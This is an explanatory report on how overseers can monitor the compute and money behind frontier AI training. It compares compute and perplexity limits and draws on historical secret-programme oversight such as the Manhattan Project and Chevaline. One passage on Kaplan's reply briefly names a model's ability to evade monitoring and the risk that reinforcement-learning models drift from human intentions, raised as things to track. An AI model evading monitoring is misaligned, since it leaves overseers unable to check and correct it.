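# How regulators and legislatures monitor the compute and money behind frontier AI training without full public disclosure

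## What overseers need to know about AI training, and why they lack it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable of its day. A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months on very large amounts of text and other data. Training takes so much hardware, electricity and money that several governments now impose legal duties based on the computing power used. The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on developers of models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. These thresholds are useful only if governments can find out who has crossed them, but there is no complete public inventory of who is training which models, on how many chips and at what cost.

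### Measuring a training run

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with text to predict what comes next. Developers first split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. For each token, the computer makes a prediction, compares it with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This stage is called pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving science problems or writing code, and the training software strengthens behaviour that scores well.

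Nearly all the computation in AI training is multiplication and addition. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor that can do many of these operations at once. A data centre is the building that houses the chips and their networking, power supply and cooling. One operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP (floating-point operation). Training compute, the total number of FLOP in a training run, measures the run's size, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed.

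Engineers have two standard ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: about two to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13), or about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, just over California's threshold.

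The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100 per cent because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. For example, 50,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, roughly that of an H100, would together perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second at 40 per cent utilisation. They would finish the same run in about 61 days.

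The first formula uses parameter and token counts, which are internal to the company, while the second uses chips and time, which leave traces outside it in sales records, buildings and electricity demand. A regulator who has all the terms can calculate the total both ways and check whether the answers roughly agree. In many current models, only a fraction of the parameters work on any one token, and the first formula should count only that fraction. Chips also run faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, so a FLOP figure alone doesn't show how much hardware was used.

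### Runs, chips and dollars

Public discussion tends to run together six quantities that answer different questions.

| Quantity | Usual unit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | FLOP | The run that produced a particular model |
| All research compute | FLOP or chip-hours | Final runs plus experiments, failed runs, data generation and tests |
| Chips owned | Chips or FLOP/s | Capacity on the company's books, including chips that serve customers; leaves out rented chips |
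| Capital spending | Money per year | Chips, buildings and power equipment that will last for years |
| Annual research expense | Money per year | Staff, rented computing, data and the year's share of equipment costs, across all projects |
| Future commitments | Money over several years | Contracts for computing or construction that has yet to happen |

The largest AI spending figures in the news are too broad to show what any one model cost to train. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $7.6 trillion in AI capital spending from 2026 to 2031. That estimate covers chips, data centres and power for the whole industry, and much of this capacity will be used to answer customers' questions rather than to train models. In the same article, a Microsoft executive puts the company's investment in its OpenAI alliance above $100 billion,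 a total that includes operating costs.

### What must be decided before a number means anything

Even the final training run has no clear boundary. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. V3 learned partly from a more powerful model, DeepSeek-R1, through a technique called distillation. The reported figure left out the cost of training R1, which DeepSeek did not publish.

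Casper and colleagues' first principle is to count all the technical resources a developer spent on a project, which settles most cases of this kind. Failed runs count, because a developer who trains several versions and keeps the best one needed the others to find it. Synthetic data (training material generated by another model), teacher models, and the fine-tuning that adapts a model after its main training also count. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches. Casper and colleagues regard that exclusion as a loophole, and the DeepSeek case suggests they are right.

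The second principle narrows the count by letting developers leave out models and datasets they downloaded for free, partly because nobody can reliably trace what went into them. A company could abuse this by releasing a half-finished model and then building on it. The suggested safeguard is for regulators to still count anything the same developer released shortly before the project, for example in the preceding six months. The proposal doesn't settle how to treat someone who fine-tunes an open model that had already passed the threshold.

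The third principle exempts work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of the data, so that the rule does not penalise companies for taking care. It is probably the easiest of the seven to stretch, since much safety work also makes a model more useful, and Casper and colleagues would require an auditable justification each time. Anthropic classed work that served safety and capability equally as capability work when it reported that about 6 per cent of the computing it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. A looser rule would have produced a higher percentage. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also lean towards over-counting capability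 work, because they expect companies to relabel their work if a limit depends on the label.

The remaining four principles concern procedure:

- Developers may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach, as when they buy answers from another company's model and cannot see the compute behind them.
- They must file an itemised report, open to audit, that explains each estimate and exemption.
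- The law should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can trade one against the other. Machine-generated data is cheap but heavy on computing, while human-written data is expensive and needs almost none.
- Regulators should revise both thresholds and standards regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year.

It is unclear how to account for basic research that later contributes to several models. The paper's definition of development also excludes staff and hardware purchases, so a report that followed it faithfully would give little information about total investment in training. The European Union has its own counting rules, so two official figures for the same model may differ.

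### Is compute worth counting?

Lawmakers chose compute as a stand-in for capability, and capability as a stand-in for risk. Compute has become a weaker guide to capability. Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute, as the research group Epoch AI explains in its work on a capabilities index. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. Because the statement covers only most of the models, the very largest may have used more.

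McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own could miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. The lower threshold is harder to enforce, because a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy only 5,000 of the chips in the earlier example for about 58 days, and 5,000 chips are much easier to overlook than 50,000.

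Compute used after training poses a separate difficulty because it isn't counted as training compute. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, and its developer can often get better answers by letting it run longer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a marked acceleration to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived.

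The standard reply, which Casper and colleagues take from a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, is that overseers can measure compute early and outsiders can verify it. A developer knows the planned size of a run before it starts, but can't get a test score until there is a model to test, and by then the company may already be using it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that compute is physical and concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. This is a good argument for using compute to choose which models to examine more closely, but a much weaker one for treating FLOP as a measure of danger.

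In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text held back from its training, and lower is better. Its logarithm, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. If those are natural logarithms, the usual convention, the typical probability on the right token rose from about 37 per cent at 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay below each one until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

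*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is Anthropic's reply, dated 4 December. In it Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit on loss. The most serious is that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives figures comparing loss with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902, while its GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite a better (lower) loss of 0.876, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

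Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game. As 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises the argument, a developer could change its training methods at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models will depart from human intentions. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

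Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP because it registers gains in efficiency. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers it to compute alone for that reason. But perplexity is harder for an outside overseer to obtain. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that third parties cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. The company has named no verifier. Training compute at least includes reinforcement learning if developers report it honestly, and the chip seller is a possible source of information besides the developer.

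### Why nobody has the full list

Commercial secrecy is the most obvious reason overseers lack this information. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) notes that reporting a training run's dates, expected FLOP and cluster size in advance would all give competitors insight into a company's costs, and that some of these facts would also give insight into its release plans. The concern is real. OpenAI acknowledged that its perplexity figures give rivals a clearer picture of where it stands, and McCandlish accepted that disclosing compute has a competitive downside.

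Companies also keep the locations of their clusters secret for security reasons, since a spy or saboteur could use them. Belfield expects this concern to fade for the largest sites, because satellites can already pick out gas turbines and power connections, and a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training.

Legislatures traditionally oversee state programmes through control of public money, which they lack over privately funded AI training. A state weapons programme needs public money, so a committee can ask about its budget even if it never sees the details. Companies fund frontier training with money from investors and customers. Listing on a stock market makes some totals public, as it has for Anthropic, but no company has to publish the cost of each model.

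Overseers also have trouble matching chips to developers. A company can rent capacity from a cloud provider, even in another country, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists this as a way around checks that rely on the location or shipment of hardware. Several tenants may share a data centre, and the same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next. The provider knows how many chip-hours it sold but may know very little about what the tenant did with them.

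A register built from product launches would miss models that never go on sale. Anthropic's chart of December 2026 included three internal models, from August, September and November, that it had not released. 机器之心 reported that the November model scored well above the strongest Claude then available to the public.

### Four ways of learning, three audiences

An overseer has four ways to learn about a training run. The cheapest is to have the developer declare it. A declaration can be detailed, and Belfield notes that the declared duration, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be roughly proportional, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions. A dishonest developer could still carefully invent consistent figures, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight.

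Third parties' records are harder for a developer to distort, because chip sellers, cloud providers and electricity companies keep them for their own purposes. The board describes one scheme in which a developer notifies its government before a large training run, and the cloud provider confirms the notification before granting access to its machines. The scheme would do little to check a developer with its own data centres.

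Inspection goes further, since the overseer or an independent verifier looks at logs, machines and staff directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a voluntary plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing by workload. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat basic logs, but argue that added auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. Another form of inspection, compute accounting, compares the chip-hours a site could have supplied with the work its operator declares.

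As a last resort, overseers can estimate from outside, but those estimates can be badly wrong. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the backslashN thread who estimates model sizes from prices and hardware, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 series on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips. After McCandlish's disclosure, Nesov halved that figure to about 25,000 and cut his estimate of the model's active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion, though the new figures are also guesses.

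Regulators, legislatures and the public need different information about AI training. A regulator needs figures for individual training runs to apply a threshold. A legislature needs to judge whether the threshold catches the right companies and whether the regulator checks what it receives, and totals and redacted reports may be enough for that. The public, including schools and job centres, wants some warning of what is coming. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in 2024, provide for public transparency, with exceptions for risk and commercial sensitivity, and for fuller disclosure to "trusted actors" such as home governments, but they do not specifically name legislatures. In practice, the fuller disclosure is likely to go to an executive agency, and if it is confidential, legislators may know no more than the public.

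### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have long debated how much a legislature must see for itself. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems by sampling an agency's work through hearings, audits and inspections. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens, companies and interest groups observe the agency and complain, and it acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer fire alarms, which take less of their time and direct them to problems that somebody cares about. A committee that holds few hearings may therefore still be overseeing an agency by responding to complaints.

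The main objection to relying on others to raise the alarm is that someone has to notice the problem first. A farmer notices losing a subsidy, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether a training run is just below or just above 10^26 FLOP, and the engineers who do know have usually signed confidentiality agreements. That is why the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as a route to verification, along with audits and technical checks. Rival companies might also raise the alarm, but they have their own motives and know little more than other outsiders.

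Scholars also disagree about what happens when overseers know less than those they oversee. Some assume that expert agencies will use their knowledge to mislead legislators, so that delegating power amounts to giving it up, while others trust oversight to correct this. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) takes up this dispute. With AI training, this gap in knowledge exists at two levels, since the developer knows more than the agency and the agency knows more than the legislature. Alerting legislators to a problem also doesn't resolve it. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that oversight based on such alerts sometimes depends on individual legislators choosing to intervene, and each member has some reason to leave that work to a colleague. A report that reaches a committee in a confidential annex still needs a member with the time, clearance and staff to read it.

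## How legislatures funded secret nuclear weapons programmes

Legislators have little control over public money if they do not know what it is paying for. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, cost about $2 billion, and nearly every member of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. In the 1970s, British MPs were similarly uninformed about Chevaline, an upgrade to the country's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. Its estimated cost had reached about £1 billion before a minister told them its name or price. Congress later set up a powerful committee with access to nuclear secrets, and Parliament obtained regular reports on expensive defence projects.

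### Paying for the atomic bomb

At the end of 1942 President Roosevelt had to decide whether to move from studying an atomic bomb to building one. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, told him that building one would cost $400 million. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes Bush's warning that having to defend the request before an appropriations committee, the body in each house that examines spending, would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Bush suggested that Roosevelt ask Congress in the spring for $315 million, on top of the project's existing funds, to spend at the president's discretion.

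Wellerstein notes from other letters that Bush also doubted whether any appropriations committee would see the bomb as more than science fiction. Keeping the project secret from Congress therefore protected it from German spies and also from legislators who might have understood the gamble and turned it down.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, held that each person should know only what the job required. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, Groves applied this rule to members of Congress too. This was workable while the project used money that Congress had already voted for the War Department. The project first drew on a budget heading called "Engineer Service-Army", and later also on "Expediting Production", a fund supervised by Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War. Neither heading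 suggested atomic research.

A few legislators knew slightly more. Patterson recalled in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that officials asking for new money had mentioned the project "in a general way" in secret sessions of the House subcommittee on military appropriations, to explain why the requests under the two headings were so large. Members could thus connect the sums with a secret project, but they had no way to judge whether the sums were reasonable.

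Senator Harry Truman came closer than most to finding out about the Manhattan Project. He chaired a Senate committee that investigated waste and mismanagement in war spending, and the project's huge building sites were an obvious subject for it. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts that the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry. The matter came up again in late 1943, when a Washington Post columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state. Wartime censors quickly had the story withdrawn. At one point the committee decided to visit the site near Pasco, Washington, where the project was building its plutonium plant, but the War Department refused.

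Senator Truman did learn something of the project's aim and, according to a biography that Wellerstein cites, told a constituent about it. The fear that legislators would talk had some basis, although nobody had formally briefed Truman or bound him to silence.

### The briefings of 1944

By early 1944 the Manhattan Project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and they doubted they could get that much without telling someone in Congress what it was for. Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to brief the leaders of both parties.

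On 18 February 1944 Stimson, Bush and Marshall briefed the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, the majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin, in Rayburn's office. Stimson described the project's history, its cost to date and the total needed to finish it. Bush explained the science and the likely destructive power of the weapon, and Marshall described how it might help to win the war. In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators, with the War Department's budget officer in place of Marshall. The senators were the two party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the chairman and senior minority member of the Appropriations Committee's military subcommittee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

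These seven legislators, out of 531 in Congress, learned the project's purpose, expected total cost and military reasoning while most of the money was still unspent. In return, the House leaders promised to steer the appropriations through committee without revealing what they were for, and the senators promised silence. The official history mentions no documents the leaders took away and no staff who examined the estimates for them. Their role was to vouch for the project to colleagues, most of whom accepted their word that the work was secret and essential.

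### Engel's questions

Secrecy was harder to keep at the building sites. By February 1945 about 120,000 people worked on the project, by Patterson's figure, and the War Department had trouble recruiting enough workers. Constituents told members of Congress about mysterious plants, waste and expensive housing. Their reports were a crude form of fire-alarm oversight, which worked because towns, roads and tens of thousands of workers are hard to hide.

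Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the military appropriations subcommittee, took the complaints seriously. He had tried to visit the project about a year earlier, but Patterson had talked him out of it. In mid-February 1945 Patterson asked another House subcommittee, which handled deficiencies (requests for extra money during the year), for permission to move other War Department funds into Expediting Production. He told its members in closed session that the project had so far spent $1.2 billion, already three times Bush's estimate. Patterson declined to answer several more questions, and nobody objected to the transfer.

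Engel objected when he heard how little the department had said. On 24 February Patterson and Groves met him in the office of John Taber, a congressman on the deficiencies subcommittee, with Taber's colleague Richard Wigglesworth also present. Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He relied instead on the reputation of the people involved, saying that Bush and other eminent scientists supported it, capable companies held the contracts, and Groves worked on it full time. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the War Department was spending public money on, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

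Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendly to the department, suggested as a compromise that Patterson show Engel a rough breakdown of the costs, with separate figures for land, roads, housing and industrial plant. The department had little time to decide, because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report the following Wednesday. Patterson advised Stimson to agree, expecting the figures to satisfy Engel "for the time being".

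The proposed breakdown covered land, roads and houses. Engel had heard rumours of waste on these items because constituents could see them. He could have learned very little from a single figure for industrial plant about whether the uranium and plutonium factories were well designed, or needed at all.

Engel's main leverage was that he could draw public attention by objecting to the money on the House floor. According to the official history, Stimson and Taber persuaded him not to by promising that he could visit some of the project's installations. Patterson had already suggested a tour by two senators and two congressmen, whom the leaders would choose for their discretion and reliability. On 10 April Stimson and Groves went to the Clinton Engineer Works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to prepare for "future trouble with Congressmen", in the official history's words.

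Roosevelt died two days later, so Truman now had to decide whether to approve the tour. The War Department had turned away his own committee. In May 1945 five members of the House Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge: Clarence Cannon, who chaired it, George Mahon, J. Buell Snyder, Taber and Engel. Groves and his district engineer guided them. The members left convinced the money had been well spent and ready to support the next year's request. Senators got no comparable visit until after Japan's surrender, when a group toured the plutonium works at Hanford.

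The visit let the five men confirm that the money had gone into real factories on a vast scale, which answered the wilder rumours. But they could not tell whether the same factories might have cost half as much, and their guides were the people whose work they were inspecting. Wellerstein puts the final cost at around $2 billion, five times the 1942 estimate. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, including the new towns and research in university laboratories. Congress never openly debated the increase while it was happening.

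The secrecy had mixed results against spies. Project security found no sign of Axis espionage. But Soviet agents were collecting information from the project's laboratory at Berkeley by early 1943, a year before the Speaker of the House received his briefing, and later obtained much more from Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) nonetheless describes the project as a template for later secret programmes, including their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

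### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy and how to oversee them. The War Department drafted a bill that favoured the military, but Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill won, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Act placed the programme under a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission with broad powers over research, materials and information. It also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house and no more than five of each nine from one party.

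The debates contained little about the committee itself. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), a study of the committee as a possible model for later ones, suggests that unease about the Commission's powers partly explains why members accepted such a strong overseer. The study also quotes two scholars, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who thought that the handful of senior members who handled the bomb's budget in secret during the war had acted as an informal joint committee. That group's success in keeping the secret may also have encouraged Congress to make the arrangement permanent.

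The most important provision was a single sentence requiring the Atomic Energy Commission to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The Commission had to volunteer information, so members did not have to guess what to ask. "Currently" mattered as much as "fully" because the committee insisted on hearing about decisions while they were still pending. Because the duty was set by statute, it had a legal force that a resolution of Congress would have lacked. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's work on atomic energy and required every other government agency to provide information on the subject when the committee asked.

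Several other powers made the duty effective. The joint committee received all bills that mainly concerned atomic energy, and it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send legislation to the floor. It could use the agencies' staff, facilities and information, and it employed about 20 people of its own at a time when most committees were limited to four professional and six clerical staff. From 1951 the Commission had to notify the committee and wait 30 days before sharing restricted data with another country. Congress later added waiting periods for other decisions, such as agreements for cooperation and long-term electricity contracts. The committee used these periods as a chance to block decisions it disliked. Congress could not directly copy that part of the design today, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down vetoes by congressional resolution.

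Despite its legal access, the committee was fairly passive in its first three years. The Commission also had a permanent authorisation, so it did not need the committee's approval for its programme each year. Congress began to require such approval for new construction in 1954 and for all the Commission's activities in 1963. Lewis Strauss, who became the Commission's chairman in 1953, tested the duty to inform the committee by withholding some material, arguing that disclosure would compromise confidential advice to the president. Senator Clinton Anderson fought him over this for years. The committee then approved Strauss's successor, John McCone, only after he gave assurances about how he would run the agency. In that dispute, the committee's influence over appointments mattered at least as much as the wording of the Act.

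Even at its height, the system informed only a small part of Congress. The joint committee had access to restricted data that other committees could not see, and it guarded that advantage. Senator Stuart Symington joined it in 1971, after the military had refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where American atomic weapons were stationed overseas. He had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many such weapons there were. The roughly 500 members outside the joint committee knew little more about the programme than they had during the war, beyond the fact that it existed.

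Once inside, Symington was shocked by how closely the committee worked with the Commission and the Pentagon. The influence of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, the chief promoter of nuclear-powered ships, disturbed him most. Craig Hosmer, a congressman on the committee, had complained in 1960 that the line between its decisions and the Commission's was blurred. Green and Rosenthal thought the committee's essential feature was its sense of mission, since its members wanted to advance nuclear power and nuclear weapons and often pushed a cautious Commission to go faster.

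Admirers credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and with most of the civilian power programme. These are achievements in promoting nuclear technology, and they are little evidence of how well the committee looked for waste or danger. A well-informed body of enthusiasts can be a strong check on an agency that is moving too slowly, as this committee was, but it is poorly placed to notice when the agency should stop.

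By the 1970s that had become a serious weakness. Critics objected that the Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and the committee shared its outlook. Congress split up the Commission in 1974. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and other committees were already taking over parts of its work. The two houses abolished it on 5 August 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service, while the law itself (US Congress, 1977) has an approval date of 20 September.

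The U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* subchapter requires that the committees that took over national security questions about nuclear energy be kept "fully and currently informed", as the joint committee was before it was abolished. Senator Mike Mansfield had also proposed a joint committee for intelligence, over objections that the CIA set out in *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, and proposals in 2026 would create one for AI.

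### Chevaline

In Britain, secrecy about nuclear weapons began inside the government. A chronology from the British Academy records that the group of ministers who authorised work on a British bomb met only once, on 8 January 1947. By the 1970s the country's main deterrent was four submarines carrying American-designed Polaris missiles. The Soviet Union had built defences around Moscow to shoot down incoming warheads, so the Ministry of Defence developed Chevaline. It gave the missiles a new front end that could manoeuvre in space and carried devices to help the warheads get through.

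Chevaline began in 1972, under a Conservative government, at an expected cost of £175 million. Labour took office in 1974 and kept it going. In 1977 the Chancellor, Denis Healey, had doubts about spending more on it, according to *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), a history by Scottish CND, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. At about the same time, the Foreign Secretary, David Owen, argued that Britain did not need to be able to destroy Moscow, which called the reason for the upgrade into question. Parliament had no part in either argument because it had no official account of the project, and many cabinet members were little better informed.

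The Conservatives returned to power in May 1979. Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament, shows that a month later the new Defence Secretary, Francis Pym, referred in the Commons to a "programme to modernise the present Polaris force" without giving its name or cost. In another debate that December, an MP complained that the Commons had had "minimal input" into decisions on nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1979).

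Pym disclosed Chevaline on 24 January 1980, in what he believed was the first Commons debate on nuclear defence for 15 years. He gave the programme's code name and a general description, said that governments of both parties had supported it, and estimated its total cost at about £1,000 million (Hansard, 1980). Development was by then nearly complete, so MPs could criticise the decision but do little to change it.

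They also had trouble examining the figure. In May 1980 Lord Gardiner asked the government how much it had spent each year and under which headings Parliament had authorised it. The government replied that yearly figures could reveal classified details of the project's phasing and scope (Hansard, 1980). The minister did say that the money had come from Vote 2 of Class I of the defence estimates, which means Parliament had been approving it all along as part of a much larger total.

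### What the Public Accounts Committee found

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee checks how departments spend money, working with the state's chief auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General. It reported on Chevaline in 1982. Robert Sheldon, who later became its chairman, summarised the case in a Commons debate in March 1984 (Hansard, 1984). The cost had risen from £175 million to about £1,000 million, or £530 million at 1972 prices, and the system was five years late. Sheldon called it unacceptable to spend such sums without accountability to Parliament.

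Inflation accounts for part of the overrun. The project cost nearly six times its first estimate in cash terms, but about three times as much at constant prices. The official total also mixed prices from different years. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard, the ministry's 1981 estimate to the committee added the actual costs already incurred to future costs at September 1980 prices. Because prices had risen steeply since 1972, this method gives a lower total than converting all the spending to 1980 prices.

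The committee took no position on whether Britain needed Chevaline, because it examines financial management and leaves defence policy to others. It normally questions civil servants, so the ministers who had kept the programme quiet were unlikely to have to defend the secrecy to it. It still had better tools than Engel had. Officials must appear before it, and the auditor agrees the facts with the department before a hearing so that members do not spend time disputing them.

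The main result was that the Ministry of Defence agreed to inform the committee about every defence project expected to cost more than £100 million over its lifetime, and the committee could ask the auditor to look further into any of them. Much like a compute threshold, the £100 million line triggered a report whether or not anybody had complained. The National Audit Act of 1983 strengthened the auditor's position by making the Comptroller and Auditor General an officer of the House of Commons with the power to examine value for money directly. Earlier value-for-money studies had usually followed from the annual check that money had gone where Parliament intended.

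The committee was still examining the ministry's Major Projects Report more than a decade later, and the 1993 edition was among the papers before the Commons in a debate (Hansard, 1995). Ministers were also more open about Trident, the American missile that replaced Polaris. In his 1980 speech, before the government had chosen a successor system, Pym said it would cost roughly £4 billion to £5 billion. By March 1982 the government was telling the Commons that Trident would cost about £6 billion at September 1980 prices (Hansard, 1982).

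Chevaline's estimated cost hardly changed after 1980. A minister still put it at about £1,000 million in Hansard (1983), when the system had been in service since the previous summer, and a later answer gave about £1,030 million. Parliamentary scrutiny probably deserves little credit for this, because development was almost finished at the time of the disclosure and little work remained that could overrun.

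### Who could check the figures

Congressional leaders heard about the Manhattan Project early enough to stop it, but they were few, sworn to secrecy, and dependent on officials for every figure. MPs learned about Chevaline too late to stop it, but because they all found out at once and in public, any of them could ask questions, and a committee with professional auditors could examine the programme. The war explains some of the difference. Roosevelt's officials feared that Germany would build a bomb first, whereas British ministers kept their secret for about eight years of peace, as power passed from one party to the other and back.

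No legislator in either country could independently check the cost while the money was being spent. Congress relied on what Stimson, Bush and Patterson told it, and eventually on a guided tour. In Britain, the defence total given to Parliament did not show Chevaline separately. A later British audit established how far the cost had risen and how late the work was, but its main estimate came from the ministry.

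The joint committee had deep access to one secret programme, but it shared little with the rest of Congress and came to identify with the people it oversaw. Britain's reports covered many more projects and went to a committee with no stake in any of them, but they were weakest on the most secret work. In *New select committee proposed to provide scrutiny of highly confidential spending* (2024), the Public Accounts Committee warned of remaining gaps in the scrutiny of nuclear weapons spending and of the special forces. Judging by the government's record elsewhere, the committee thought these areas probably had failing projects that Parliament could not see, and it asked for a new committee to examine them.

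## How Congress came to oversee secret intelligence budgets

Several of the legislators who had got the Manhattan Project's funding through Congress without explaining it soon did the same for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which Congress created in 1947 to gather and analyse foreign intelligence. For almost thirty years, a few senior members approved the CIA's budget, and the rest voted for it without knowing its size. Since the late 1970s, two permanent committees have examined intelligence spending, with security-cleared staff and a legal right to information, but they discovered only in the mid-1990s that the agency in charge of spy satellites held billions of dollars in unspent funds.

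### The CIA Act of 1949

In 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, said in closed hearings that some payments were too sensitive for normal paperwork. He said that for these payments, even restricted channels should carry only a general certificate signed by the director. Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history published by the CIA, recounts that the agency prepared a detailed case for every provision of its bill but hardly needed it. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in 1949, and the House passed it by 348 votes to 4.

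The CIA Act let the agency transfer money to and from other departments, so Congress could vote its budget under unremarkable headings in the State and Defense appropriations. The agency could also spend money without following the rules that bound the rest of the government. It could account for confidential or emergency spending "solely on the certificate of the Director", which left outside auditors nothing to examine.

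Each year the president's budget office sent the two appropriations committees a secret letter with the CIA's request and the accounts that concealed it. The committees' reply, which stated the amount they had approved, was in effect the agency's appropriation. In the early years the chairman of the House committee was the only member who knew both the total and which accounts held it, and only three staff members in Congress also knew. From 1951 the agency also had a contingency reserve for unforeseen operations, which it could use without a new vote. The reserve paid for the first work on the U-2 spy plane, and by the mid-1950s it made up about a quarter of the CIA's budget.

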